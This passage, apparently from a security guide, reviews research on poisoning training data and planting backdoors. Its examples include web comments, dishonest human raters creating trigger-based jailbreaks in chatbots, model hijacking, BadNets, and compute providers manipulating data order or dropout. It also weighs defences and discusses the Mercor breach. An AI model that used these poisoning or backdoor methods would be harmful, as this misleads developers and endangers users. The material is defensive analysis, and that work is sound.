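Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic fine-tuning after pretraining, so they do not claim to have shown a complete attack. In a smaller test, they fine-tuned the model with the German backdoor on German questions with English answers, and the backdoor almost disappeared. But these examples trained directly against the planted behaviour, and a developer would often not know which behaviour to target.

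Graf and colleagues tested short texts claiming that one company or its products are better than a competitor's. This kind of poison has no trigger and is better suited to comments. A clean model with 1.3 billion parameters favoured the promoted company over its competitor 52.5% of the time, and poisoning 0.1% of the training tokens raised this to 71.5%. Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on sample requests and good answers, then reduced the difference from a clean model from 19.0 to 2.6 percentage points, a drop of about 86%. For the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, the difference fell from 18.6 to 7.4 points, or about 60%.

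If this trend continued, a campaign of false claims would barely affect a large finished chatbot. But the experiment covers only three pairs of companies, and its largest model is tiny by current standards.

Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with their backdoor, which succeeded more often in larger models. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on clean data, the average success rate with the naturally occurring trigger was 13.1% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Results varied widely between training runs, from 24.4% to 83.5% at 1.7 billion. The average success rate also rose with model size when the trigger was the rare string.

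Instruction tuning may weaken a preference for one company more than a backdoor because it covers many ordinary questions where the preference can show up, but rarely includes the backdoor's trigger. This is a guess, since the two studies also differ in their training steps and in how they measure success. Until someone tests both kinds of poison in the same models, a developer shouldn't count on fine-tuning to clean a poisoned model.

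### Putting the two estimates together

Graf and colleagues combine their own estimate with the 250 documents from the gibberish experiment. An attacker who tries pages at random would need, on average,

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 192,000 pages

to get 250 poisoned pages into the training set. Only 3.4% of those pages have comments, so the attacker would post about 6,500 comments. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting.

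The calculation combines two experiments that used different kinds of poison, and its result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row of the table after the first changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Pages to try | Comments to post |
|---|---|---|
| 250 comments are enough, and every page with comments accepts new ones | 192,000 | 6,500 |
| Only the 23% of comment pages that require no account accept new ones | 850,000 | 6,500 |
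| The comments must add up to 420,000 tokens | 6.5 million | 220,000 |
| The developer rewrites the text, and 1.2% of gibberish poison survives | 16 million | 545,000 |

The third row adjusts for length, because the poisoned documents in the experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words has about 50. Souly and colleagues varied the number of documents but not their length, so it is unclear whether an attack depends on the number of poisoned documents or the number of poisoned tokens. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned data, which would make the number of documents the better measure. If the number of tokens matters instead, the attacker would need about 34 times as many comments.

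The last row concerns synthetic rewriting, in which a language model rephrases web pages as cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues rewrote several hundred poisoned pages, gibberish survived in 1.2% of them and false claims in 65.3%. The 250 figure comes from gibberish poison, which rewriting removes almost completely. If all three changes in the table applied at once, the attacker would have to try about 2.4 billion pages.

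False claims survive rewriting much better, but nobody has established a number like 250 for them. The smallest amount that Graf and colleagues tested was 0.001% of training tokens, or about 10,000 comments for their largest model. That amount shifted the model's preference by 11.2 percentage points before instruction tuning and 2.3 points afterwards. An attacker would have to attempt about 8 million pages to get that many comments into the training set.

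The strong results for harmful commands needed far more poison. One-thousandth of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, or 2 million comments of average length. At the rates above, the attacker would have to try about 1.5 billion pages. However, an attacker can also publish long documents on their own websites. The 0.13% rate does not apply to those, and the attacker might get far more poison into a dataset this way with much less effort.

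On this evidence, a developer should assume that a determined outsider can get some hostile text into the pretraining data. A crude backdoor that breaks the model's output is plausible, at least before fine-tuning and if the developer does not rewrite the pretraining text. There is much weaker evidence that web comments alone could plant a harmful backdoor that survives all of training.

### What the checks catch

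The most direct remedy for the expired-domain attack is for a dataset's publisher to record a cryptographic hash of each image. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes, so users can discard any download whose hash no longer matches. Six datasets adopted such hashes after Carlini and colleagues reported the problem.

Harmless changes to an image also change its hash. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had the original hash. Rejecting every image with a changed hash would have discarded 62% of those still online, although most of the changes were probably just resizing or recompression. A matching hash also doesn't show that the original file was harmless. If someone poisoned a page before the publisher recorded its hash, the poisoned version passes the check. For Common Crawl, there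 is no trusted earlier copy to compare with. A developer can still hash its own download to detect later tampering by a dataset host or compute provider.

Delaying a Wikipedia snapshot would protect it more than publishing a hash would. According to Carlini and colleagues, editors reverse about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Holding the snapshot for a day and applying the corrections made in that time would leave about a tenth of the bad edits instead of half.

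Web text, unlike data written to order, usually comes without a contract or an identifiable author, but a developer can record where and when it collected each passage. Such records help with the risk from comments. Graf and colleagues suggest marking which parts of a page came from visitors, so that the developer can remove them or filter them more strictly. They also suggest comparing copies of the same page from different crawls and treating newly added comments as riskier. Removing all comments would prevent attacks through them, but would also discard genuine discussions. Source records don't show whether text is hostile, but once someone finds a poisoned page, the developer can use them to search for other material from the same place.

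Existing quality filters remove most pages, whether poisoned or not, so they leave the proportion of poisoned pages almost unchanged. In Graf and colleagues' test, 5.5% of pages with inserted poison passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their natural comments. The filters still help when an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned pages rather than their proportion, because the attacker has to post more comments to get the same number through.

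A filter designed to find poisoned documents would have to be very good. If it catches 90% of them, an attacker who needs 250 must get 2,500 as far as the filter, and if it catches 99%, the attacker must get 25,000 that far. Wrongly deleting 0.1% of a dataset does little harm, but reviewing the deletions by hand would be difficult because the few poisoned documents would be mixed in with many harmless ones. Hu and colleagues add that their poisoned documents read like ordinary text and that one of their two triggers is also ordinary text, which leaves a filter little to detect.

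Rewriting is most effective against poison that depends on exact wording. When Graf and colleagues tested it on pages containing a trigger and a harmful answer, the trigger survived in 6.7% of pages and the harmful answer in 70.0%. Rewriting can therefore break a backdoor but leave harmful content in the training set. It is unclear whether a trigger made of ordinary text would disappear as often. The developer also has to trust the rewriting model, which another company may have trained on its own web data.

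Reading a random sample by hand works well against a high percentage of poison and badly against a small fixed count. Suppose that 260 billion tokens make up 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and that staff read 100,000 at random. The chance of drawing at least one poisoned document is

1 − (1 − 250 / 260,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 9%

To raise this to 95%, they would have to read about 3.1 million documents, which would take 52,000 hours at one minute each. If 0.1% of the documents were poisoned instead, reading 3,000 would be enough. These figures assume that the reader recognises every poisoned document, which is reasonable for a page of gibberish but optimistic for a comment that praises a car. A replay audit would not catch the documents the reader missed, because it tests whether the provider ran the agreed training, not whether the data are harmful.

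A company that downloads a pretrained model, like the one in the earlier example, can't run any of these checks on the pretraining data. It can ask which checks the supplier ran, and it can limit what the model can do. Hu and colleagues consider limiting the model more practical than trying to guarantee clean data, because a backdoored agent still has to issue its harmful command openly. The company can run the agent in an isolated environment, allow only approved commands, or require a person to confirm risky ones. These limits would not stop a model from repeating a false claim, since that requires no command.

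## Judging paid data suppliers and human raters

A company can read everything a data vendor delivers and, under the contract, hold the vendor responsible if the data turn out to be bad. But paid data also gives an attacker some advantages that the web does not.

Fine-tuning datasets are small, so each example counts for more than a page in a large web dataset. One of the 16,000 sample replies in the earlier example makes up about 0.006% of its dataset, while one web page among 260 million makes up 0.0000004%. A web author also has to get a page past crawlers and filters, whereas a customer who has paid for a reply will normally use it. The model usually learns from paid data late in training, when few later steps could weaken a planted behaviour.

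For some attacks, a single contributor could supply enough poisoned data. The language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, for example, needed only 50 to 90 examples. Someone who writes 500 words an hour could produce 90 replies of 300 words in 54 hours of paid work.

The customer has a contract with the vendor but rarely knows who did the work. Mercor, the supplier of expert contractors mentioned earlier, has gathered about 50,000 of them, according to *S 22 godine osnovali startup i postali milijarderi* in Forbes' Croatian edition. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports that Mercor doesn't tell its contractors whose model they are training. This makes it harder for an attacker to target one developer, but the attacker could still plant a backdoor and later try the trigger on several public chatbots. If the vendor subcontracts, the customer may not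 even know which company recruited the contributors.

### What each product lets a contributor change

The simplest product is labels. The vendor's workers sort items that the customer supplies, for example by marking comments as abusive or harmless. A dishonest labeller can change the labels but not the comments, so any trigger has to occur in the comments already. The labeller might mark every abusive comment about one politician as harmless, and a filter trained on these labels would then let such comments through.

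Written answers give a contributor more freedom. Someone who writes both a sample request and its reply controls the input and what counts as the correct answer, as a web author does. They can put a trigger in the request, or write good replies that recommend one product slightly too often. They can also give deliberately wrong answers on a subject the customer can't judge, such as heart medication.

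With preference ratings, the contributor only picks the better of two answers, but dishonest choices can still shift the reward model's later scores.

A grading rubric lists criteria and the points each is worth, and another model uses it to score the answers of the model being trained. Suppose a rubric for a medication question gives six points for naming a dangerous interaction and four for clear advice. If its author adds two points for mentioning a certain brand, training will favour answers that mention it. The model being trained attempts the same question many times, so one line in a rubric can affect thousands of scores. But rubrics are short and written in plain language, so an odd criterion is easier to spot than a bias spread over many ratings.

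Vendors also sell practice environments for reinforcement learning. An environment might be a copy of an online shop in which an AI agent handles refunds, and a program that checks whether the agent succeeded. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat actions that pass the check. A dishonest supplier could write a check that also accepts an unsafe shortcut, such as paying a refund without verifying the customer, and the agent could then learn it.

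An environment is also software that runs on the customer's machines, so its supplier belongs in two rows of the earlier inventory, as a data vendor and as a code supplier. Unless the customer isolates the environment from the training program, a hostile supplier could try to take over the run and become a training-level adversary. The other four products don't give contributors that opportunity, provided the customer treats the files only as data.

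### How many dishonest ratings it takes

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an attacker who works as a rater. The attacker writes requests for harmful help, adds a secret trigger word to them, and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. The attacker wants the chatbot to refuse harmful requests as usual but comply with any that contain the trigger.

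The attack starts with the reward model. For each comparison, it computes a score r for both answers, and training lowers this loss:

loss = −log( 1 / (1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)) )

The loss is small when the rater chose the answer with the higher score. Suppose the model gives a safe answer a score of 2 and a harmful one a score of 0. If the rater chose the safe answer, the loss is about 0.13. If the rater chose the harmful one, the loss is about 2.13. The gradient on the difference between the scores is also about seven times as large in the second case. Honest ratings do little to cancel its effect because they lack the trigger.

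Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack on about 42,500 comparisons from a public dataset that Anthropic had collected. They measured how often the reward model scored the safer answer higher. On prompts with the trigger, poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, or about 212, lowered this rate from 73.3% to 42.5% for a model with 7 billion parameters. Poisoning 5% lowered it to 28.2%. On prompts without the trigger, the rate stayed at about 74%, so an ordinary test would have shown nothing wrong.

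Getting the backdoor into the chatbot itself took about ten times as much poisoned data. At the usual settings, the backdoor appeared only when 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, in models with both 7 and 13 billion parameters. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes its own answers, and the attacker supplies only some of the prompts. The corrupted reward model can reward a harmful answer only if the chatbot happens to write one, which is more likely to happen when there are more poisoned prompts.

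A poisoning rate of 3% was enough to create a backdoor when the researchers ran reinforcement learning for two passes instead of one, though the backdoor was weaker. It was also enough when they poisoned only conversations about murder, but that backdoor worked poorly on other topics.

Rando and Tramèr consider poisoning 5% of the comparisons probably impractical for a real attacker, but that depends on how the vendor divides the work. In this dataset, 5% is about 2,100 comparisons, which would take 71 hours at two minutes each. If 20 raters split the work equally, each supplies 5%. If 1,000 raters do, the attacker would need 50 accomplices or false identities.

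Every run used a dataset of the same size, so it is also unclear whether the share or the number of poisoned ratings matters. The researchers suspect the share, because poisoning 3% of the ratings and training on them for two passes had less effect than poisoning 5% and training for one. If the number matters instead, as it seems to for some backdoors planted through web text, collecting more honest ratings would not help much.

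The attack depends on arrangements that a customer can change. In the experiment, the same person wrote the prompt and rated the answers, the developer reused those prompts for reinforcement learning, and nobody checked the ratings. Filtering out harmful prompts would be a poor fix, because developers collect them deliberately to teach the model to refuse. The results are a reason to check ratings, but they date from 2023 and concern models that are small by current standards, so the 5% threshold may not apply to a model trained today.

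### A second task hidden in the training data

A contributor who supplies a large part of a dataset can train the owner's model to perform a second task, which goes beyond attaching one wrong answer to a trigger. In the hijacking attack that Salem and colleagues introduced in 2021, the attacker contributes pictures that look like the owner's but also carry the content of the second task. A separate network makes each of these from two pictures, one resembling the owner's data and one from the second task. It learns to keep the result close to the first in its pixels and close to the second in the features that an ordinary image classifier extracts.

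The attacker also matches each answer in the hidden task to one of the owner's labels. If the owner's model recognises objects and the hidden task is reading digits, "airplane" might stand for 0 and "automobile" for 1. The attacker adds the disguised digits to the training set under those labels. Once the model is in service, the attacker disguises a new digit the same way, submits it, and reads the answer "automobile" as a 1. The attacker must be able to add to the model's training data but needs no information about the model itself.

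Salem and colleagues tested the attack with three standard image collections. The last column compares the hijacked model with one trained on clean data.

| Owner's task | Hidden task | Accuracy on the hidden task | Accuracy on the owner's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | Reading digits | 99.0% | 89.2% (0.5 points lower) |
| Classifying faces | Reading digits | 99.5% | 81.6% (1.2 points higher) |
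| Recognising objects | Classifying faces | 73.7% | 85.9% (3.8 points lower) |
| Classifying faces | Recognising objects | 58.6% | 84.2% (3.8 points higher) |

The paper is inconsistent about the harder tasks. The figure for the last row is 58.6% in the introduction but 56.8% in the results section, and one passage swaps the two hidden tasks. The order of the hidden tasks in the table matches the paper's further experiments on the same pair. Salem and colleagues attribute the gains on the owner's task to the extra pictures, which may have kept the model from fitting its original data too closely.

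With digits as the hidden task, the owner would have little chance of noticing the attack from the test score. Submitting ordinary digits wouldn't reveal the task either, because the hijacked models classified undisguised digits no better than chance. But an owner who had trained a similar model before might well question an accuracy loss as large as 3.8 points.

The main limit on the attack is the amount of data it needs. The object classifier trained on 50,000 genuine pictures and 40,000 disguised ones, so the attacker supplied 44% of the dataset. For digits, 10,000 disguised pictures (17%) worked equally well. For faces, halving the number of disguised pictures to 20,000 reduced accuracy on the hidden task from 73.7% to 63.2%. One annotator among hundreds could not contribute that much data, but a vendor that delivers the whole dataset could, as could someone who had broken into the vendor's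 systems.

The disguised pictures also contain visible flaws, so a person who looked through a delivery might find them. Automatic cleaning was less useful. When the researchers passed every input through a network that removes noise, accuracy on the hidden digits fell to 11.1%, but accuracy on the owner's own task also fell by 37.2 points.

Attackers hijack a model to get free computing and to make someone else take the blame. They now have less reason to do this to general chatbots, because anyone can ask a public chatbot to classify a picture. The attack still makes sense against narrow models that a company offers openly, or when a chatbot would refuse the hidden task.

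### The Mercor breach

In March 2026, hackers reached Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects programs to AI services. Nolan (2026) explains in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that a group called TeamPCP had planted malicious code in the library to collect login credentials. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*, citing the trade publication SecurityWeek, says the attackers used a LiteLLM maintainer's compromised credentials to publish two malicious versions, which stayed online for about 40 minutes. People typically download the library millions of times a day, and even one million a day would mean about 28,000 downloads in 40 minutes.

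Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected and said it had hired outside investigators. Most of the more alarming details come from Lapsus$, a gang that extorts companies by threatening to publish their data. Nolan reports that the gang claimed up to four terabytes, including source code and database records, while The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* reports a claim of hundreds of gigabytes. The gang published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not answer questions about these claims.

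Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, says the stolen data were allegedly on sale for $1 million, less than Mercor pays its contractors in a day. He adds that outsiders don't know how much of it was training data and how much was information about people. The price is therefore weak evidence of what the thieves had.

Meta stopped working with Mercor indefinitely after the breach. OpenAI continued its projects but investigated whether its training data had been exposed, and told reporters that its users' data were unaffected, according to Benzinga's *Meta halts work with Mercor after major breach*. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic was also investigating. Meta had still not resumed work by July, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). That month, Mercor announced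 it was buying Deeptune, which makes practice environments. If Mercor ships these environments to customers, a future breach could put hostile code on their machines.

These reports all describe theft, and none mentions altered training data, but tampering could have gone unnoticed. Credentials that let someone read a dataset often let them edit it too, and investigators looking for stolen files may not compare every record with its original. A customer could check the data against copies it made before the breach, but for data it received later, it would have to rely on Mercor's records.

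Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* reports that in late 2026 the founders of two Mercor competitors, Micro1 and Scale AI, criticised the company for selling training data to Chinese developers. Mercor's chief executive confirmed that it had Chinese customers but said they accounted for less than 1% of its revenue. He denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* says the company planned to open an office in Asia the following year and hoped to win more such business.

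Other vendors besides Mercor also sell to both American and Chinese AI developers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. The coverage does not connect these sales to the breach.

Selling the same data to several customers is more relevant to a buyer worried about poisoning. According to Inc. Russia, Micro1 can sell some ready-made datasets to several customers at once, at a gross margin of 80–90%. A poisoned example in a shared dataset would reach every buyer, much as a poisoned web page reaches every developer that copies it. A customer should ask whether the data it is buying is made only for its own use.

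### Which checks on vendors work

Mercor's experience suggests that identity checks are not enough to keep hostile contributors out. Five former employees told Forbes that the company had suspected since November 2024 that North Korean operatives were working for it under stolen identities. Some had allegedly worked on projects for American AI developers, including Anthropic. Colleagues considered them among the best at programming tasks, and the company had trusted one of the first suspects to lead a project. They may have wanted only the wages, but quality checks would not have caught them if they had had other aims. Mercor has since set up an anti-fraud team and hired an outside company to verify identities.

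A data supplier's own staff can also let people in. According to several former employees, the manager of Mercor's Anthropic account hired his brother and father as "experts" and paid them hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. Mercor found out when payments to contractors exceeded what it had billed to Anthropic. Mercor says it recovered the money and no customer lost any. This kind of payment check would have missed a relative who submitted poisoned work for normal pay.

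Checking people more closely also means collecting more data about them that can be stolen. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reports that at least seven class actions over the breach had been filed by 23 April. The suits allege that it exposed interview recordings, facial data and screenshots of contractors' computers. Mercor disputes the claims.

Another option is to have several people label the same item and keep the majority answer. Suppose 5% of labellers are hostile, they all give the same wrong answer, and the vendor assigns three people to each item at random. The chance that at least two of the three are hostile is

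3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

Taking the majority vote of three labellers cuts the poisoned share from 5% to 0.7%, but triples the cost. It works best for questions with a clear answer. If honest labellers are right 95% of the time, a single hostile labeller among the three succeeds in about 10% of cases, because at least one of the other two has to be wrong. If honest labellers agree with the intended answer only 70% of the time, as may happen with matters of taste, that rises to 51%.

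For preference ratings, a cheaper measure is to have one person write the prompt and another rate the answers. Rando and Tramèr mention this in a footnote as a way to improve robustness. An attacker could then put a trigger in prompts but couldn't control how an honest rater judges the answers. Two attackers could still succeed if the vendor's system paired them, so the vendor should assign prompts to raters at random. Voting doesn't work for written answers, since everyone writes a different one, but a second expert can review them. For subjects the customer doesn't understand, that expert should come from another vendor.

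Planted test items, whose correct answers the vendor already knows, mainly catch careless raters. Someone who picks at random between two answers has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting 20 test items right. A targeted attacker answers honestly except on items that contain the trigger. The test items don't contain the trigger, so they miss the attacker for the same reason that an ordinary test set misses a backdoor.

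Signed delivery records help customers detect tampering after the work is finished. The vendor computes a hash of every example, records who contributed it and when, and signs the list with a secret key. The customer can then check that the files it received are the ones the vendor signed. Like the image hashes described earlier, the signature doesn't help if someone poisoned an example before the vendor signed the list, and an intruder who stole the key could forge it. Having each contributor sign their own work when they submit it would be safer, because an intruder would then need many keys instead of one.

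These records also help when prevention fails. If the vendor discovers a year later that a contributor used a false identity, the customer can find everything that person contributed, remove it and retrain the model. For the company in the earlier example, retraining would cost about $1,152 in rented machines. Without the records, it might have to discard all 16,000 replies, which cost $192,000.

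### How much poison a training set-up tolerates

A vendor can also limit how much data any one contributor supplies. To choose a sensible limit, the customer has to know how much poisoned data it takes to plant a backdoor in its model. In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) propose a way to measure this without knowing which attack to expect.

The method plants a backdoor that is deliberately easy to learn. Its trigger is a random pattern covering 5% of each input, whereas realistic attacks use small or subtle triggers. An attacker would have little reason to use such a large pattern, because a patch of that size can often fool a model that was never poisoned. The customer trains the model repeatedly with increasing amounts of this poison and records how often the backdoor works. The resistance point is roughly the share of poisoned data at which the backdoor reaches half its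 maximum success rate. Realistic backdoors should need more poison, so this share is an estimated lower limit for them.

The second part of the method searches for training settings that raise the resistance point. Developers already try different learning rates, batch sizes and similar settings to improve accuracy. Mithridates adds resistance as a second goal in the same search, so developers don't have to change the training program. The table shows the resistance point before and after the search, with the corresponding number of poisoned examples in brackets.

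| Task | Training examples | Resistance point before | Resistance point after | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing photos | 60,000 | 0.035% (21) | 0.120% (72) | 2.2 points |
| Smiling faces | 162,770 | 0.031% (50) | 0.121% (197) | 1.4 points |
| Ten kinds of object | 50,000 | 0.006% (3) | 0.032% (16) | 2.8 points |
| 1,000 kinds of object | 1,281,167 | 0.004% (51) | 0.010% (128) | 3.3 points |
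| Whether one text implies another | 2,490 | 0.402% (10) | 1.566% (39) | 1.3 points |

Before the search, the share of examples varies by a factor of 100 between tasks, while the number of examples varies by only a factor of 17. A quota set as a number of examples may therefore transfer better between datasets than one set as a percentage, although these tasks differ in more than size.

The more realistic backdoors needed more poisoned images. On the task with ten kinds of object, a single-pixel trigger had a resistance point of 97 images before the search and 294 after it. For a clean-label attack, the figures were 9 and 33. With the improved settings and a quota of 50 images per contributor, the single-pixel attacker would need six identities and the clean-label attacker one. A quota low enough to stop the clean-label attack would require more than 1,500 contributors to supply 50,000 images.

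Better settings can't close that gap without a large loss of accuracy. On the same task, raising the resistance point about ninefold lowered accuracy by 15 points, and raising it about a hundredfold lowered accuracy by 42 points, which would leave the model nearly useless. Higher resistance also made models worse at recognising rare categories. When the researchers removed 90% of the cat pictures, models trained with the resistant settings recognised cats less well than those trained with the ordinary ones, presumably because a model that learns little from a few poisoned examples also learns little from a few genuine ones.

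The experiments covered only classifiers, so the figures don't apply to a chatbot. The company in the earlier example could adapt the procedure to its own model, but it would have to invent an equally simple backdoor for written replies. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained 27 models for each measurement. At $1,152 a run, that would cost the company about $31,000, which is affordable compared with the price of the data. Their search used 360 models, which would cost about $415,000, so the company would probably have to run a much smaller one.

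Raising the resistance point protects a model only if poisoning more data takes the attacker more effort or money. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov assume that the amount needed is roughly proportional to the share of the data the attacker controls. This assumption seems reasonable for data from many users, because each additional account takes effort to create and keep. It also holds for paid raters as long as quotas and identity checks force the attacker to recruit more people, though the wages the vendor pays those raters cover part of the attacker's expense.

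The assumption fails when someone takes over the vendor. An intruder with the right credentials could alter 5% of a delivery about as easily as 0.05%, and quotas on individual contributors would not restrict them. The measurement can still help the customer plan an audit. If the resistance point for a dataset of 16,000 replies were 1%, an intruder would have to alter about 160 of them. Comparing 300 randomly chosen replies with the contributors' signed originals would then find at least one altered reply about 95% of the time.

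## Judging a compute provider that could alter the training

Comparing a vendor's files with signed originals shows that the right data reached the training machine, but not that the machine trained on it, because the compute provider controls what happens after the data arrives.

### What the provider can change in each step

In the taxi-fare example, one honest step moves the weight from 2 to 2.5, closer to the correct value of 3. Someone who runs the machine can change any part of that step:

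| Part of the update rule | What the provider does | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | Follows the agreement | 2.5 |
| Old weights | Starts from 0 instead of 2 | 1.5 |
| Batch | Leaves out the 2 km ride | 2.2 |
| Learning rate | Uses 0.4 instead of 0.1 | 4.0 |
| Gradient | Reverses its sign | 1.5 |
| New weights | Writes a number into memory | Any value |

The provider can ruin a run by changing only the learning rate. At 0.4, the next step takes the weight from 4 back to 2, and the weight then alternates between those two values forever. The provider can also interfere with the random numbers that set the starting weights, the order of the examples and, in some models, which parts of the network take part in each step.

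Crude changes like these would usually make the model fail an accuracy test. A provider who wants to be paid, or to attack the model later, has to make changes that the test doesn't detect.

### BadNets and the hired trainer

In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues worked through such an attack from start to finish. A customer sends the provider training data and an architecture, which specifies the number, size and type of the model's layers. The provider returns the trained weights. The customer tests the model on examples the provider has never seen and accepts it if its accuracy reaches an agreed level. The provider can train however it likes but can't change the architecture, so it can't attach a separate trigger detector and must instead find weights that both perform accurately on ordinary inputs and respond to the trigger.

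In one set of digit experiments, the trigger was a single bright pixel in a corner that is normally dark. For each of the 90 ordered pairs of digits, the researchers trained a classifier to mistake the first digit for the second when the pixel was present. The error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an honest classifier's, and no more than 0.09% of triggered images failed to get the attacker's label. The researchers planted these backdoors with poisoned examples, but training sometimes worked only after they changed the learning rate and batch size, which a data contributor could not have done.

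They then trained a classifier for US traffic signs on a dataset of 8,612 images. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, meant to make the classifier label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

| Version | Accuracy on clean signs | Stop signs with a sticker classified as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Honest classifier | 90.0% | Not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
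| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The attack also worked outside the dataset. When the researchers put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, the classifier labelled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The bomb version's accuracy on clean speed-limit signs was 76.3%, compared with 88.3% for the honest classifier, a drop that the average accuracy does not show. A customer who tested each type of sign separately might have rejected this version, but the other two versions lost less accuracy.

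Gu and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor survives when someone adapts the model to a new task. They started with a classifier for US signs that chose wrong labels at random when a sign had a yellow square sticker. They retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs and left the earlier layers, which detect shapes, unchanged. The resulting model correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs but only 61.6% of those with the sticker. A model adapted from a classifier without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The sticker had reduced accuracy on US signs to 1.3%, so retraining removed most of the backdoor's effect but not all of it.

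The paper's abstract gives a larger drop, 25%, which matches a strengthened version of the attack. The researchers found neurons that responded only to the trigger and multiplied the weights leading into those neurons by 20 before the retraining. Accuracy on Swedish signs with the sticker fell to 45.1%, about 25 points below the honest model, but accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%. The strengthened attack requires direct access to the weights.

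Defenders later made use of such neurons. One method, fine-pruning, removes weights that stay inactive on clean data. Another, Neural Cleanse, searches for an unusually small change to the input that forces a particular answer. Attackers have since developed methods that need neither poisoned data nor small patches. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues planted backdoors by altering the weights of trained image classifiers. Neither defence removed the backdoors without making the model unusable.

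### Genuine data in a harmful order

A provider can also do damage using only the customer's examples, by changing their order. Suppose the taxi model trains on one ride at a time. A 1 km ride costs 4 euros because of a minimum charge, and a 2 km ride costs 6. Starting from a weight of 2, with a learning rate of 0.1, training on the short ride first moves the weight to 2.4, and the long ride then moves it to 2.88. In the opposite order, the weight moves to 2.8 and then to 3.04.

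The difference arises because the first step changes the weight at which the program computes the second gradient. For this model, the result of two steps is

new weight = old weight − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²h₂g₁

where η is the learning rate, g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the first and second ride at the old weight, and h₂ is how fast the second gradient changes as the weight changes. The first two terms give 3.2 in either order. The last term is −0.32 if the short ride comes first and −0.16 if the long one does. It is small for a single pair of steps, but a run contains thousands, and an attacker can look for an order in which these effects add up.

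Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, tested this on a ten-class object classifier that normally reached 90.5% accuracy. Their attacker could not see the model, so it trained a smaller stand-in on the same data and used the stand-in's losses to sort the examples. A compute provider wouldn't need a stand-in because it has the real model.

Changing the order of whole batches reduced accuracy to between 78% and 80%. Sorting individual examples and forming new batches from them reduced the best accuracy much further, to between 26% and 31%. The models reached that peak in the first epoch, while the attacker was still collecting data, and later did little better than guessing.

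The weaker attack, which changed the order of whole batches, depended on reusing the batches from the first epoch. When the data were resampled every epoch, it lowered the test score by at most 1.6 points. It also had little effect on a news article classifier. So a harmful order can sabotage training, but severe damage would be obvious from the test score, and subtler attacks may do very little.

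Reordering genuine data is not enough to plant a backdoor, so the attacker also has to choose which examples appear in a batch, repeating some and omitting others. The attacker looks for unaltered pictures whose combined gradient resembles that of a poisoned batch. Because the update rule uses only the gradient, the weights then move in roughly the same direction as they would with poisoned pictures.

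The attack's success rate varied with the trigger and the batch size. With a flag-like pattern as the trigger and full access to the model, the attack succeeded on 91% of triggered images at the best batch size and 69% at the worst. With a trigger of nine white lines, the best result was 34%, while a normally trained model gave the attacker's label about 11% of the time. Ordinary data poisoning succeeded more than 99% of the time.

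A provider that can insert poisoned examples in memory therefore has a more reliable option than attacking with genuine ones. Using genuine examples helps mainly when the customer checks that every training example matches the original dataset. The customer could still detect the attack by checking which examples were used at each step.

### Dropout that isn't random

Even if the customer fixes the order of the examples, the provider may still control other random choices. Many networks use dropout, which sets a share of a layer's values, chosen at random, to zero at each training step so that the network doesn't depend on a few of them. *Dropout Attacks* (Yuan, Oprea and Tan, 2023) studied an attacker who controls only which values become zero. The share of zeros stays at the agreed level and the remaining values are correct, so checking those two properties doesn't reveal the attack.

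Always dropping the largest values stopped a model from learning to classify ten kinds of object. Its accuracy was 10.5%, about the same as guessing, compared with 82.8% after honest training.

A more selective version removed only the values that came from pictures of apples, one of the dataset's 100 classes. The model never recognised an apple afterwards, but its overall accuracy fell only from 60.9% to 59.7%, because few of the pictures showed apples.

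The version of the attack that was hardest to notice made the model label too many pictures as apples. The attacker kept a small group of neurons out of normal training and trained them only on a few apple pictures, which biased them towards that label. The model found 98% of the apples, up from 80.2%, but the share of its "apple" labels that were correct fell from 81.7% to 47.1%. If the test set contains 100 apples among 10,000 pictures, the model wrongly labels about 110 other pictures as apples, compared with about 18 for a model trained without the attack. The extra errors hardly affect overall accuracy, which was 61.2%.

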